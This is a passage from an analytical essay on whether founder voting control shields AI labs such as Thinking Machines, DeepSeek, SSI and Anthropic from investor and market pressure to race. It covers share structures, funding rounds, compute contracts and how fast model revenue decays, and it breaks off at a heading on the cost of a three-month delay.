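Thinking Machines also gained researchers from other AI companies. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, came from Anthropic, and its chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, came from Meta.

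### How the market for researchers presses on a founder

A founder with voting control can refuse a takeover but can't stop researchers from resigning. Refusing a takeover can make resignation more tempting, because a sale might have let employees turn their shares into cash. The would-be buyer can then offer employees money individually, so the founder has to give them reasons to stay.

Pay is the most obvious reason, and at a young lab part of it depends on the share price. Thinking Machines expected to close a $5 billion round in November 2026 that valued it at $40 billion before the new money. A researcher's 0.1% stake was worth $12 million at the July 2025 valuation and would be worth $40 million at the new one, ignoring dilution in between. That is still far less than the $100 million or more that Meta reportedly offered some researchers, and it is harder to turn into cash. Murati therefore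 needs a high share price to keep her staff, even though no investor can outvote her.

Researchers also want enough compute to try out their ideas. In March 2026 Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines, which agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest hardware, starting in 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. Thinking Machines may not have to pay all of that itself, but the sum is at least ten times its latest funding round. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was discussing a round of $5 billion to $6 billion in September, with Nvidia supplying about half. If that round goes ahead, Murati would depend on Nvidia for chips and for much of the money to buy them.

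Staff and investors also look for signs that a lab is succeeding, so a founder who needs to impress them has a reason to avoid long gaps between announcements. Thinking Machines announced a new model, Inkling 2 Small, on 6 November, while the funding round was still open, though the timing may have been a coincidence. The model scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so the company was still well behind the leading labs.

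There is little sign that this pressure made Thinking Machines cut its safety testing. The company withheld Inkling 2 Small's weights, the numbers that would let anyone run or modify the model, until outside testers had finished, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. It expected to publish them a week later. The delay did the company little harm, however, since customers could already use the model through Tinker, its tool for adapting AI models.

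Departures could make investors lose confidence and lower the share price, which would lead more people to leave. That has not happened at Thinking Machines, whose valuation more than tripled while it was losing founders. The departures may also have had causes other than pay, such as disagreements about the research. They show that a founder's voting control can't by itself keep a team together, but not how much sooner Murati released anything because of them.

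### DeepSeek and a founder with his own money

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had less need to please investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it raised no outside money until 2026. He owned about 90% of it before then, according to RB.RU's *Разработчик DeepSeek увеличил свою оценку до $50 млрд*. DeepSeek therefore faced almost no pressure from shareholder votes or share prices in its first few years, which made it close to a pure test of the argument for founder control.

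DeepSeek competed hard anyway. Its V3 and R1 models attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. It updated its existing models over the next year or so, then released a new flagship, V4, in April 2026. The long wait for V4 is weak evidence of caution, because the company also had to make the model run on Huawei's chips.

DeepSeek then made a 75% discount on its V4 Pro model permanent. This made V4 Pro about 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input text and 35 times cheaper for output, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. An owner who doesn't need quick profits can afford to charge very little, which makes it harder for other labs to pay for their own research and compute. So Liang's freedom from investors may have increased the pressure on those labs.

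DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and cannot recall them once others have downloaded them, so it has more reason than most labs to finish its safety tests before release.

In mid-2026 DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes and cannot sell for five years. These terms come from press reports, and The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify them.

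Liang supplied about $3 billion of the money himself. If all the money raised bought new shares at a $50 billion valuation, his stake fell only from 90% to about 83%. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, and also told them that this research came before short-term profits.

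The five-year ban on selling goes further than super-voting shares because it blocks much of the pressure investors can exert through the share price, as well as through votes. But it does not oblige anyone to invest again, and DeepSeek may need more money as its models grow.

Liang could probably demand such terms because he had money of his own. The technology company Tencent had been ready to buy 20% of DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report cited by RB.RU, but it invested about $1.5 billion for a stake of roughly 3%. A founder who needed the money more urgently might have had to give Tencent voting rights.

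Unlike the other investors, a Chinese state fund invested $150 million directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time. Its stake of about 0.3% is far too small to outvote Liang, but the Chinese government can influence DeepSeek through its laws even without owning shares.

DeepSeek's behaviour counts against the view that labs race mainly because shareholders make them, but it doesn't show which other pressure mattered most. Liang may have been responding to rivals, or he may have wanted to build general AI as soon as he could.

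### The price of SSI's insulation

SSI is a better example of insulation working. In its first two years it released no product and gave no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026), while OpenAI, Google and others released one model after another. That may have changed since. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, expected the company's first model within days. But Singh describes no released model in an October account of SSI.

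A lab may not need founder control to stay out of the product market. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 research labs founded over two years, fewer than 35% of which had released anything commercial. Investors seem willing to wait for a young lab if they believe in its researchers.

Outsiders know that SSI stayed out of the market for at least two years, but because the company keeps its research secret, they can't tell how fast or how carefully it was working.

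SSI stayed much smaller than its competitors. The table compares it with two of them, using NPR's count of Anthropic's staff and Garfinkle's total for OpenAI's funding. Globes puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, and The Economist puts it at $8 billion.

| | SSI | Larger labs |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in 2025 | About 20 | More than 1,000 each at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Employees in late 2026 | More than 50 | 5,300 at Anthropic |
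| Money raised by autumn 2026 | $7–8 billion | More than $180 billion at OpenAI |

Sutskever thinks such comparisons exaggerate the difference. He told Patel that other labs spend much of their compute on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects, whereas SSI could use all its compute for research. Patel answered that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever maintained that SSI had enough compute to test whether its ideas worked, but accepted that much more compute helps a lab build the best possible system.

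In July 2026 SSI accepted an investment from Nvidia, worth about $5 billion according to both Globes and The Economist. SSI said the investment would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). According to Exame, Nvidia agreed only after seeing some of SSI's secret research. Sutskever had been able to refuse Meta, but he still had to satisfy an investor to get the chips he wanted.

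Globes also reports that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. It names no source, and Sutskever had begun to argue for earlier releases nine months before, so investor pressure is unlikely to be the only reason if SSI does launch a model.

SSI may still come under financial pressure. If Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years is right, $8 billion would give SSI between $400 million and $1.6 billion a year to spend, even if it had spent nothing so far. That is well below what OpenAI was already spending on experiments in 2025. To keep up, SSI would have to raise much more money or start selling something.

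## Anthropic before and after its stock-market listing

Anthropic could not stay out of the market as SSI did, because it has products to sell and thousands of employees to pay. Its seven co-founders, who all came from OpenAI, say they adopted founder control to protect their mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic was private until 19 November 2026, so its case shows how the same people acted before they had public shareholders and, so far only briefly, afterwards.

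### Pressure before the listing

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was under an "incredible" amount of commercial pressure. Anthropic did not file for a listing, even confidentially, until June. Amodei presents Anthropic as more careful than its rivals and gains little by admitting to such pressure, so his remark is fairly believable. But it doesn't show how much of the pressure came from investors.

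Anthropic loosened its safety rules the same month. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, effective 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

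Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone achieves little if rivals carry on. It later took the same position in its prospectus, though Mowshowitz notes that it will still let outside evaluators work inside the company. The race model described earlier partly supports this reasoning, because in that model a leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. The new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge in that situation. It may also make rivals less willing to hold back, since Askell and colleagues found that companies cooperate more readily when they expect others to cooperate.

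Anthropic had no public shareholders when it made this policy change, so they could not have caused it. But it had private investors, including Amazon and Google, and may already have been preparing for a listing. In 2024, TIME had questioned whether Anthropic's structure could withstand pressure from such large companies. The change shows that a lab can weaken its safety commitments without being publicly traded, but it does not show that Anthropic would have done so without investors.

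Customers and competitors could also put pressure on Anthropic. Five customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that competition, the loss of senior staff or rapid growth could pull it away from its mission. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show how strong each pressure was.

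Anthropic also held some products back while it was private. It limited access to Mythos Preview because the model was unusually powerful for cybersecurity work. It chose not to develop image and video generators, and told prospective investors that it wanted to use its compute for research and safety, The Straits Times reports. Restricting Mythos Preview is better evidence of caution, because leaving out image and video models also freed compute for products that compete directly with OpenAI's and Google's.

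### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's listing documents divide its shares into five classes. The table combines descriptions from Financial Express with voting figures from the final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
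| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| F | One share, held by the co-founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain special matters only | No |

Class N shares keep Anthropic's largest business partners from voting on general matters. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, not counting extra shares that the banks running the sale could buy. If either sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes, but the votes count only towards the 49.9% that all Class A holders share.

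Anthropic's charter resets the number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share for each shareholder vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If there were 1,000 Class A votes, the founders' share would carry about 1,004, or 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, the founders' share would carry about 2,008 votes, still 50.1%.

According to UA.News, Anthropic says its structure has no direct precedent among public companies. That may be true of the whole arrangement, but Ford had already given a family a fixed percentage of the votes.

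No single founder controls the Class F share. Each of the seven members of Founder LLC has one vote, so four can usually decide how to use the share, as Protos points out, although some decisions need a larger majority. The members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president), Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

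If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A votes. The seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, but they could if one abstained or left. Other shareholders might then decide the result, but they have very little power when four founders agree.

### The founders' total vote

The founders have about 61% of the general vote. The Class F share carries 50.1%, and the seven founders' own Class A shares add about 11 percentage points. After the listing, each founder owned about 3.2% of the Class A shares. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the vote, so each founder's holding carries 1.6% of the total, the figure Financial Express reports from the prospectus.

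The Class F share alone accounts for 50.1%, so a reported total of 51.1% is too low. It would leave only one percentage point for the founders' own shares, less than a single founder has.

The founders don't have to vote their own shares the same way. If four of them outvoted the other three inside Founder LLC, the four would have about 56.5% of the general vote and the three dissenters 4.8%, so the four would win even if every other shareholder joined the dissenters.

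Without the Class F share, the founders would have had about 22% of the Class A votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives this as part of the reason for the plan, since an even split among seven people leaves each with a modest stake. The founders own at most about 16% of the whole company, because Amazon and Google own 28% of it in non-voting shares. Zuckerberg has a similar percentage of Meta's votes with 13.5% of its equity.

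### Who could dismiss Dario Amodei

Public shareholders could not have replaced most of Anthropic's directors even without the Class F share, because the trust elects four of the seven. The threat that shareholders will remove the founder (*S* in the earlier calculation) was therefore already small. The Class F share gives the founders the decisive vote on the remaining three seats and on other general matters, which helps them block an unwanted merger.

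Amodei could still lose his job. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the trust can choose and remove a majority of them. The trust cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit explains, and it does not run the company or set its strategy. It also needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats, so it might not get its choice for all of them. Even so, Amodei's position is less secure than Zuckerberg's or Musk's.

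The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees choose new members by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they lose no money if its share price falls.

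According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote on special matters through Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates based almost entirely on how many of their own shares they have pledged to charity. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as a way to break ties on some corporate issues.

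This gives employees a formal role in the kind of dispute that divided OpenAI in 2023, when staff had to threaten to leave before the directors gave way. At Anthropic, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust if its directors tried to remove Amodei for moving too fast, or if the directors wanted to move faster than the founders did.

Linking Class E votes to charitable pledges gives more power to employees who will keep less of the money from their shares. These employees may be more willing to accept a costly delay, but they may also want a high share price because it makes their donations larger.

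Fried and Reiter rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026), but pointed out that before the listing a large enough majority of investors could overrule the trust. Giving that power to founders and employees protects Anthropic better from outside investors, but does less to protect the public if the founders and employees themselves want to move fast.

### When founder control ends

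The founders lose their special vote if too few of them remain. A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving "cause" for removal. If fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The process takes at least 540 days, or about 18 months. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

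Although founders with a fixed percentage of the votes can generally sell as many shares as they like, Anthropic's founders must keep enough to remain in Founder LLC. This requirement prevents them from holding power with almost no financial stake, but it also gives them a lasting reason to care about the share price.

Class E shares expire with the Class F share. Public investors would then gain real power over general votes, but the trust would still elect a majority of the directors. Class A shareholders would elect the rest.

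The founders are unlikely to lose control soon. All seven have stayed for more than five years, and at least five would have to leave without eligible successors for their control to end. Mowshowitz expects it to last well beyond the time Anthropic expects "the singularity", when AI progress would become extremely fast. If so, the founders will still be in charge when the company makes its most important decisions about safety.

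### The founders as guardians of the mission

Anthropic presented its founders as stewards of its mission and warned prospective investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities even if that hurt shareholders in the near term. People who bought shares after that warning have less reason to complain if the company holds back a profitable model. Anthropic's structure also spreads power among seven people, while SpaceX's gives it to one.

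The founders have pledged 80% of their personal Anthropic equity to charity. Each held about 239 million shares after the listing, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If the share price fell by 10%, a founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, but about $1.6 billion of that would have gone to charity, so the personal loss would be about $400 million. The pledge therefore weakens one selfish reason to rush, though $400 million is still a large loss and a founder may care just as much about the money meant for charity.

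Critics object that outsiders have to trust the seven founders' judgment. Protos quotes Anthropic's warning that ordinary shareholders cannot decide a vote "regardless of how they vote". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but notes that a small group's views on safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Anthropic's models for years. Spreading power among seven people offers less protection if they think alike, and these seven have worked together for years and include a brother and sister.

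Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it would sound like a normal company to investors. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If Anthropic did soften its message, investors affected how it described its priorities before any of them could vote as public shareholders. That would be evidence of pressure through the share price, because the company had to persuade people to buy its shares. It would not show that investors affected its decisions about models.

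Anthropic's record offers evidence both that founder control relieves the pressure to race and that it doesn't. The founders limited access to Mythos Preview when they could have sold it more widely, but their company also dropped its pledge to pause when rivals were close. Voting control lets the founders make either choice, and no outside shareholder can hold them to a promise.

### A prospective investor who asked for delay

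Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller who urged Anthropic to pause its listing, helps oversee investments for the city's public pension funds, so he made the request as a potential shareholder as well as a political critic.

Pension funds own shares across the economy and have to pay pensions for decades, so they have reason to worry about more than the profits of any one company. If Anthropic earned more by taking a risk that damaged many other businesses, such a fund could lose money overall, while a founder whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares could gain.

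Anthropic listed anyway. Levine could not have stopped it by voting, because the city's funds would have had only a small part of the 49.9% of votes available to Class A shareholders. The funds could refuse to buy shares, but Anthropic did not need them to buy because it had orders for several times the number on offer.

His request shows that investors do not always want speed, though one official cannot speak for investors in general. Those who placed the orders did so knowing about the founders' voting power and the company's warnings. They may have agreed with Anthropic's approach to safety, or simply expected the company to make money.

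### Money from the listing

Anthropic estimated that it would raise about $117 billion, after fees, from the listing and a simultaneous private share sale. The public sale raised about $81 billion before the banks bought extra shares. The private sale raised another $26 billion from Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, all of which received non-voting Class N shares.

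Google and AMD had already offered some of this money. Google's $10 billion reduced its earlier financing offer by the same amount, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier commitment of up to $5 billion. But Anthropic received this $12.5 billion immediately, without having to meet the original conditions. For example, it no longer had to reach certain milestones in installing AMD's chips before it could use AMD's first $2.5 billion.

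Selling shares to the public therefore eased the pressure to race that comes from needing investors' money, but exposed Anthropic more to pressure from its share price. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes, and the listing added to that. With that much money, it can wait longer before asking investors for more, so a fall in its share price does less immediate harm. How long the money lasts depends on Anthropic's compute commitments, which were far larger than its cash and short-term investments.

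Several of the private buyers also sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic. They have no general votes, but their contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent. Zinner adds that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressed Anthropic to act differently.

### The share price and employees' wealth

Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each before they began trading on Nasdaq. On 20 November they fell back almost to $83 before closing at $88.91, about 7% above the sale price. By 24 November they were below $83. The fall did not reduce the money Anthropic had raised, because investors were trading with one another.

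Such changes affect employees directly. NPR estimated that their shares were worth $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the 5,300 staff. That average is misleading if it includes the founders, whose shares were worth about $139 billion at the offer price; without them it would be about $18 million. Holdings probably also differ widely between early employees and recent hires.

If employees' $232 billion stake fell in value by 10%, they would lose about $23 billion on paper. They might then press managers to release a model that could raise the share price, or they might find a competitor's offer more attractive. Anthropic would also need more shares to make a new researcher the same offer, and the founders could not prevent that with their 61% of the votes. A grant worth $10 million takes about 120,000 shares at $83 each, but about 167,000 at $60.

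A listing can also make employees more independent. Staff at a private company may have to wait until the company arranges a sale of their shares, as OpenAI's staff often did. Once they can sell on the stock market, they have less reason to stay for the money. A wealthy employee can afford to resign over safety, but can also afford to leave a company that seems to be falling behind.

Investors were already judging Anthropic by its quarterly results before it listed. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz called this poor growth by the company's standards. Bettors on prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4%. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's, and he expected a better fourth quarter because of a stronger new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

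If he is right, pressure from rivals reaches Anthropic's employees through the share price. When a competitor releases a better model, customers spend less with Anthropic, and investors then value the company less. Employees' shares lose value even if no investor has asked Anthropic to hurry. Releasing a good model late could therefore reduce both the company's sales and the value of its employees' shares.

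There is no clear sign yet that the share price has changed Anthropic's decisions about safety or releases. Two weeks of trading is too little to judge by, since the company will have planned most of its work for those weeks before it listed. A better test would be whether Anthropic delays a finished model after a disappointing quarter, when employees' shares have already lost value and a rival is offering something better.

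## Anthropic's compute contracts and short-lived products

Anthropic has promised its suppliers several times as much money as it has, and most of its revenue comes from models released only months earlier. Both facts make a delay costly, no matter who controls the votes.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use or whether its next model will be safe to release. It tells investors it has to book this early because it expects the supply of compute to limit AI development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

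The table follows the list of contracts in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which is based on the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026. SpaceXAI is SpaceX's AI business, and Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 and more from 2027 | Only after a default |
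| Google and others (more Google-designed chips) | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery in 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026–July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026–April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
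| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026–May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only for a serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda does not secure a site in time; otherwise only for a serious breach or missed deliveries |
| AMD | Probably more than $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

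The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts set minimum payments that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than the minimum. For example, if it used only $100 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, it would still owe the other $10 billion.

### Why the published totals differ

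Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to about $900 billion because they count different contracts at different dates. The lower figures appeared before Anthropic published its own total. In early November, Anthropic put the total at $895 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company raised it to $900.9 billion a week later. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives an intermediate figure.

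| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | TechCentral.ie | Chips and servers that Anthropic has committed to rent since late 2025, without cancellable or planned contracts |
| $518 billion | Reuters | Contracts with six suppliers in a confidential September draft, including a SpaceX contract that Anthropic could cancel |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News | The $417 billion plus the chips due in 2028–2031 |
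| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every contract in the previous table, adding minimums, maximums and estimates together |
| $895–901 billion | Hindustan Times, Observer | Anthropic's own total through 2045, without the chips due in 2028–2031 or the AMD contract |

UA.News is probably wrong to date the $417 billion to the end of 2025. Anthropic's purchase commitments were only about $55 billion then, and several of its largest contracts began in 2026.

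Without the two contracts that Anthropic excluded, the contracts with stated amounts in the first table add up to $637 billion. At least $260 billion of Anthropic's own total must therefore come from contracts that it did not describe in October, or that it signed or enlarged later. Adding the two excluded contracts would take the total above $1 trillion. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* describes a large portion of the commitments, but not all of them, as non-cancellable.

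### Fixed bills and variable revenue

Anthropic has made far more commitments to its suppliers than its customers have made to it. Usage-based sales made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some large customers have agreed to minimum payments, but many could reduce or cancel their spending at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026).

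This arrangement helps Anthropic while it is growing. Compute and infrastructure cost 251% of its revenue in early 2025 but only 48% in the second quarter of 2026, because revenue grew much faster than those costs. The proportion rose to 58% in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and had about $17 billion in revenue. If revenue had been 10% lower that quarter with the same compute costs, the proportion would have been 64%. The lost $1.7 billion would have roughly quadrupled Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million, before any savings on fees to sales partners.

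A delayed model can have the same effect if customers go to a competitor or spend less while they wait. In the earlier calculation of what a delay costs a founder, the lost customers belong in *R* and the idle compute in *F*.

In late 2026, however, little of Anthropic's compute was likely to sit idle. Demand for Claude exceeded the company's capacity, and in the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a higher price than it pays under its long contracts. If it held back a model, it could give the spare chips to its researchers or use them to serve more customers with older models. Idle compute would cost it much more if demand weakened.

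Anthropic also worries that new chips could do the same work for far less money while it is still paying for old ones, according to The Indicator from Planet Money's *The two most interesting risks to Anthropic* (2026). That gives the company a reason to earn what it can from rented chips while they are still competitive.

### How long the money would last

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, and about the same amount at the end of September. It expected to raise about $117 billion more from its stock-market listing and the private share sale alongside it, for a total of about $249 billion. It must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year from 30 September. The total would cover about three and a half years of commitments at that rate, even if Anthropic had no revenue.

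This calculation leaves out salaries and other costs, but it also leaves out revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic could therefore delay a model by several months and still pay its suppliers.

Anthropic would have to keep growing for several years. The $249 billion is less than a third of its $900.9 billion in commitments, and the annual payments will probably rise. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending.

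Anthropic's leaders chose to sign these contracts, so they created some of the pressure themselves. They could have kept more freedom to wait by buying less compute or insisting on contracts they could cancel, but they might then have fallen behind rivals. The SpaceXAI contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, but it leaves Anthropic some freedom because the company can give notice from early 2027.

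### Suppliers who own shares

Google, Amazon, Nvidia and several other suppliers own Anthropic shares that carry no general votes. Amazon also has no board seat or observer seat. These companies therefore have little formal say over Anthropic's management.

They have other rights under their contracts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the financing that Google and Amazon offer, and *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (UA.News) describes Broadcom's financing.

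- Google will provide up to $10 billion more, the amount left after its purchase of shares during the listing. Some of this depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses a target.
- Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a target for compute capacity.
- Broadcom will lend up to $42 billion towards the rent on its own equipment. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions.

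Broadcom's loan could make a delay more expensive for Anthropic. If Anthropic had borrowed the full $42 billion and then missed the revenue conditions, it would owe about $1.7 billion more in interest each year. Broadcom could also convert the debt into shares at 85% of the market price, which would give it about 18% more shares than converting at the full price. The conversion would reduce other shareholders' stakes, but the founders' special share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote.

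The penalties for failing to pay are harsher. Some defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease debt due immediately, according to *Broadcom выдаст Anthropic кредит на $42 млрд под закупку чипов* (2026), and the company could use only a limited part of Broadcom's loan to pay it. Anthropic acknowledges that having Broadcom as both supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest.

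Broadcom's support also makes borrowing cheaper. Semafor's *Anthropic needs a co-signer* reports on about $36 billion of loans for Anthropic's chips. The $31 billion that Broadcom was guaranteeing would carry interest of 4.75% to 5%, while lenders were discussing 8.75% to 9% for the part that relied on Anthropic's credit alone. On $31 billion, that difference comes to about $1.2 billion a year in interest.

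No public evidence shows that a supplier has used any of these rights to make Anthropic release a model sooner. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's revenue targets, so the conditions may have had little effect yet. But the terms could still influence releases without a supplier demanding one, because Anthropic's managers know the consequences of missing a target.

Anthropic says raising money through a listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding, which would reduce its dependence on a few powerful suppliers.

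### Renting from rivals

Google, Amazon and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, rent it compute and sell Claude to their cloud customers, but they also compete with it by developing their own AI models. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through these three companies. Anthropic warns that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if they reduced its compute or raised the price.

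They would also lose by harming Anthropic. Google expects about $121 billion from its cloud contract with Anthropic, according to the November filing, and owns more than 13% of Anthropic's stock. If Anthropic failed, Google would have one fewer competitor but would lose a very large customer and much of its investment.

SpaceX is a more direct rival. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from its prospectus about renting Anthropic part of the Colossus II data centre, where SpaceX was also training its own model, Grok 5. Anthropic originally agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. The later figure of $3.1 billion a month comes to $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the $7.7 billion that SpaceX spent on AI equipment and buildings in the first three months of 2026. SpaceX has to spend some of that money running the data centres, but the payments could still cover much of the cost of developing a competing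 model.

Either company can end the arrangement, so Musk, who controls SpaceX, could take the capacity back for his own models after the initial periods. By then Anthropic may be paying almost as much for it each quarter as it paid for all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors through a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply buildings and power and Anthropic leases the equipment. But the plan has also led it to sign more long-term contracts.

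### How quickly models lose their value

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter" came from models less than six months old, according to an AFP article published by TechCentral.ie in late October 2026. "Last quarter" most naturally means July to September, when 80% of revenue would have been about $13.6 billion. It could also mean April to June, the last quarter for which the October prospectus gave full accounts, when 80% would have been about $9.3 billion.

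The figure does not mean that the revenue would disappear if Anthropic stopped releasing models. Many customers who switch to a newer Claude model would have kept paying for the older one if they had no choice. But Anthropic says each new version has increased its sales, and AFP notes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long.

Prices also fall quickly. The investment research firm Morningstar calculates that the price of processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. A steady decline would be about 15% a month, or 38% every three months. At that rate, a model released three months late would have to compete with much cheaper models of similar quality. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, and OpenAI cut the price of one of its main models by 80%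 in July.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, add to the competition. They trail closed models by about four months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model four months ahead of the best open one, then holds it back for three months. If open models keep improving at the same pace, Anthropic will have only one month to sell the model before an open competitor catches up.

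Customers don't always choose the cheapest model. On Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to different AI models, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks total spending on AI would not shrink even after a 90% price cut, as long as usage kept growing at its current pace.

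### What a three-month delay might cost

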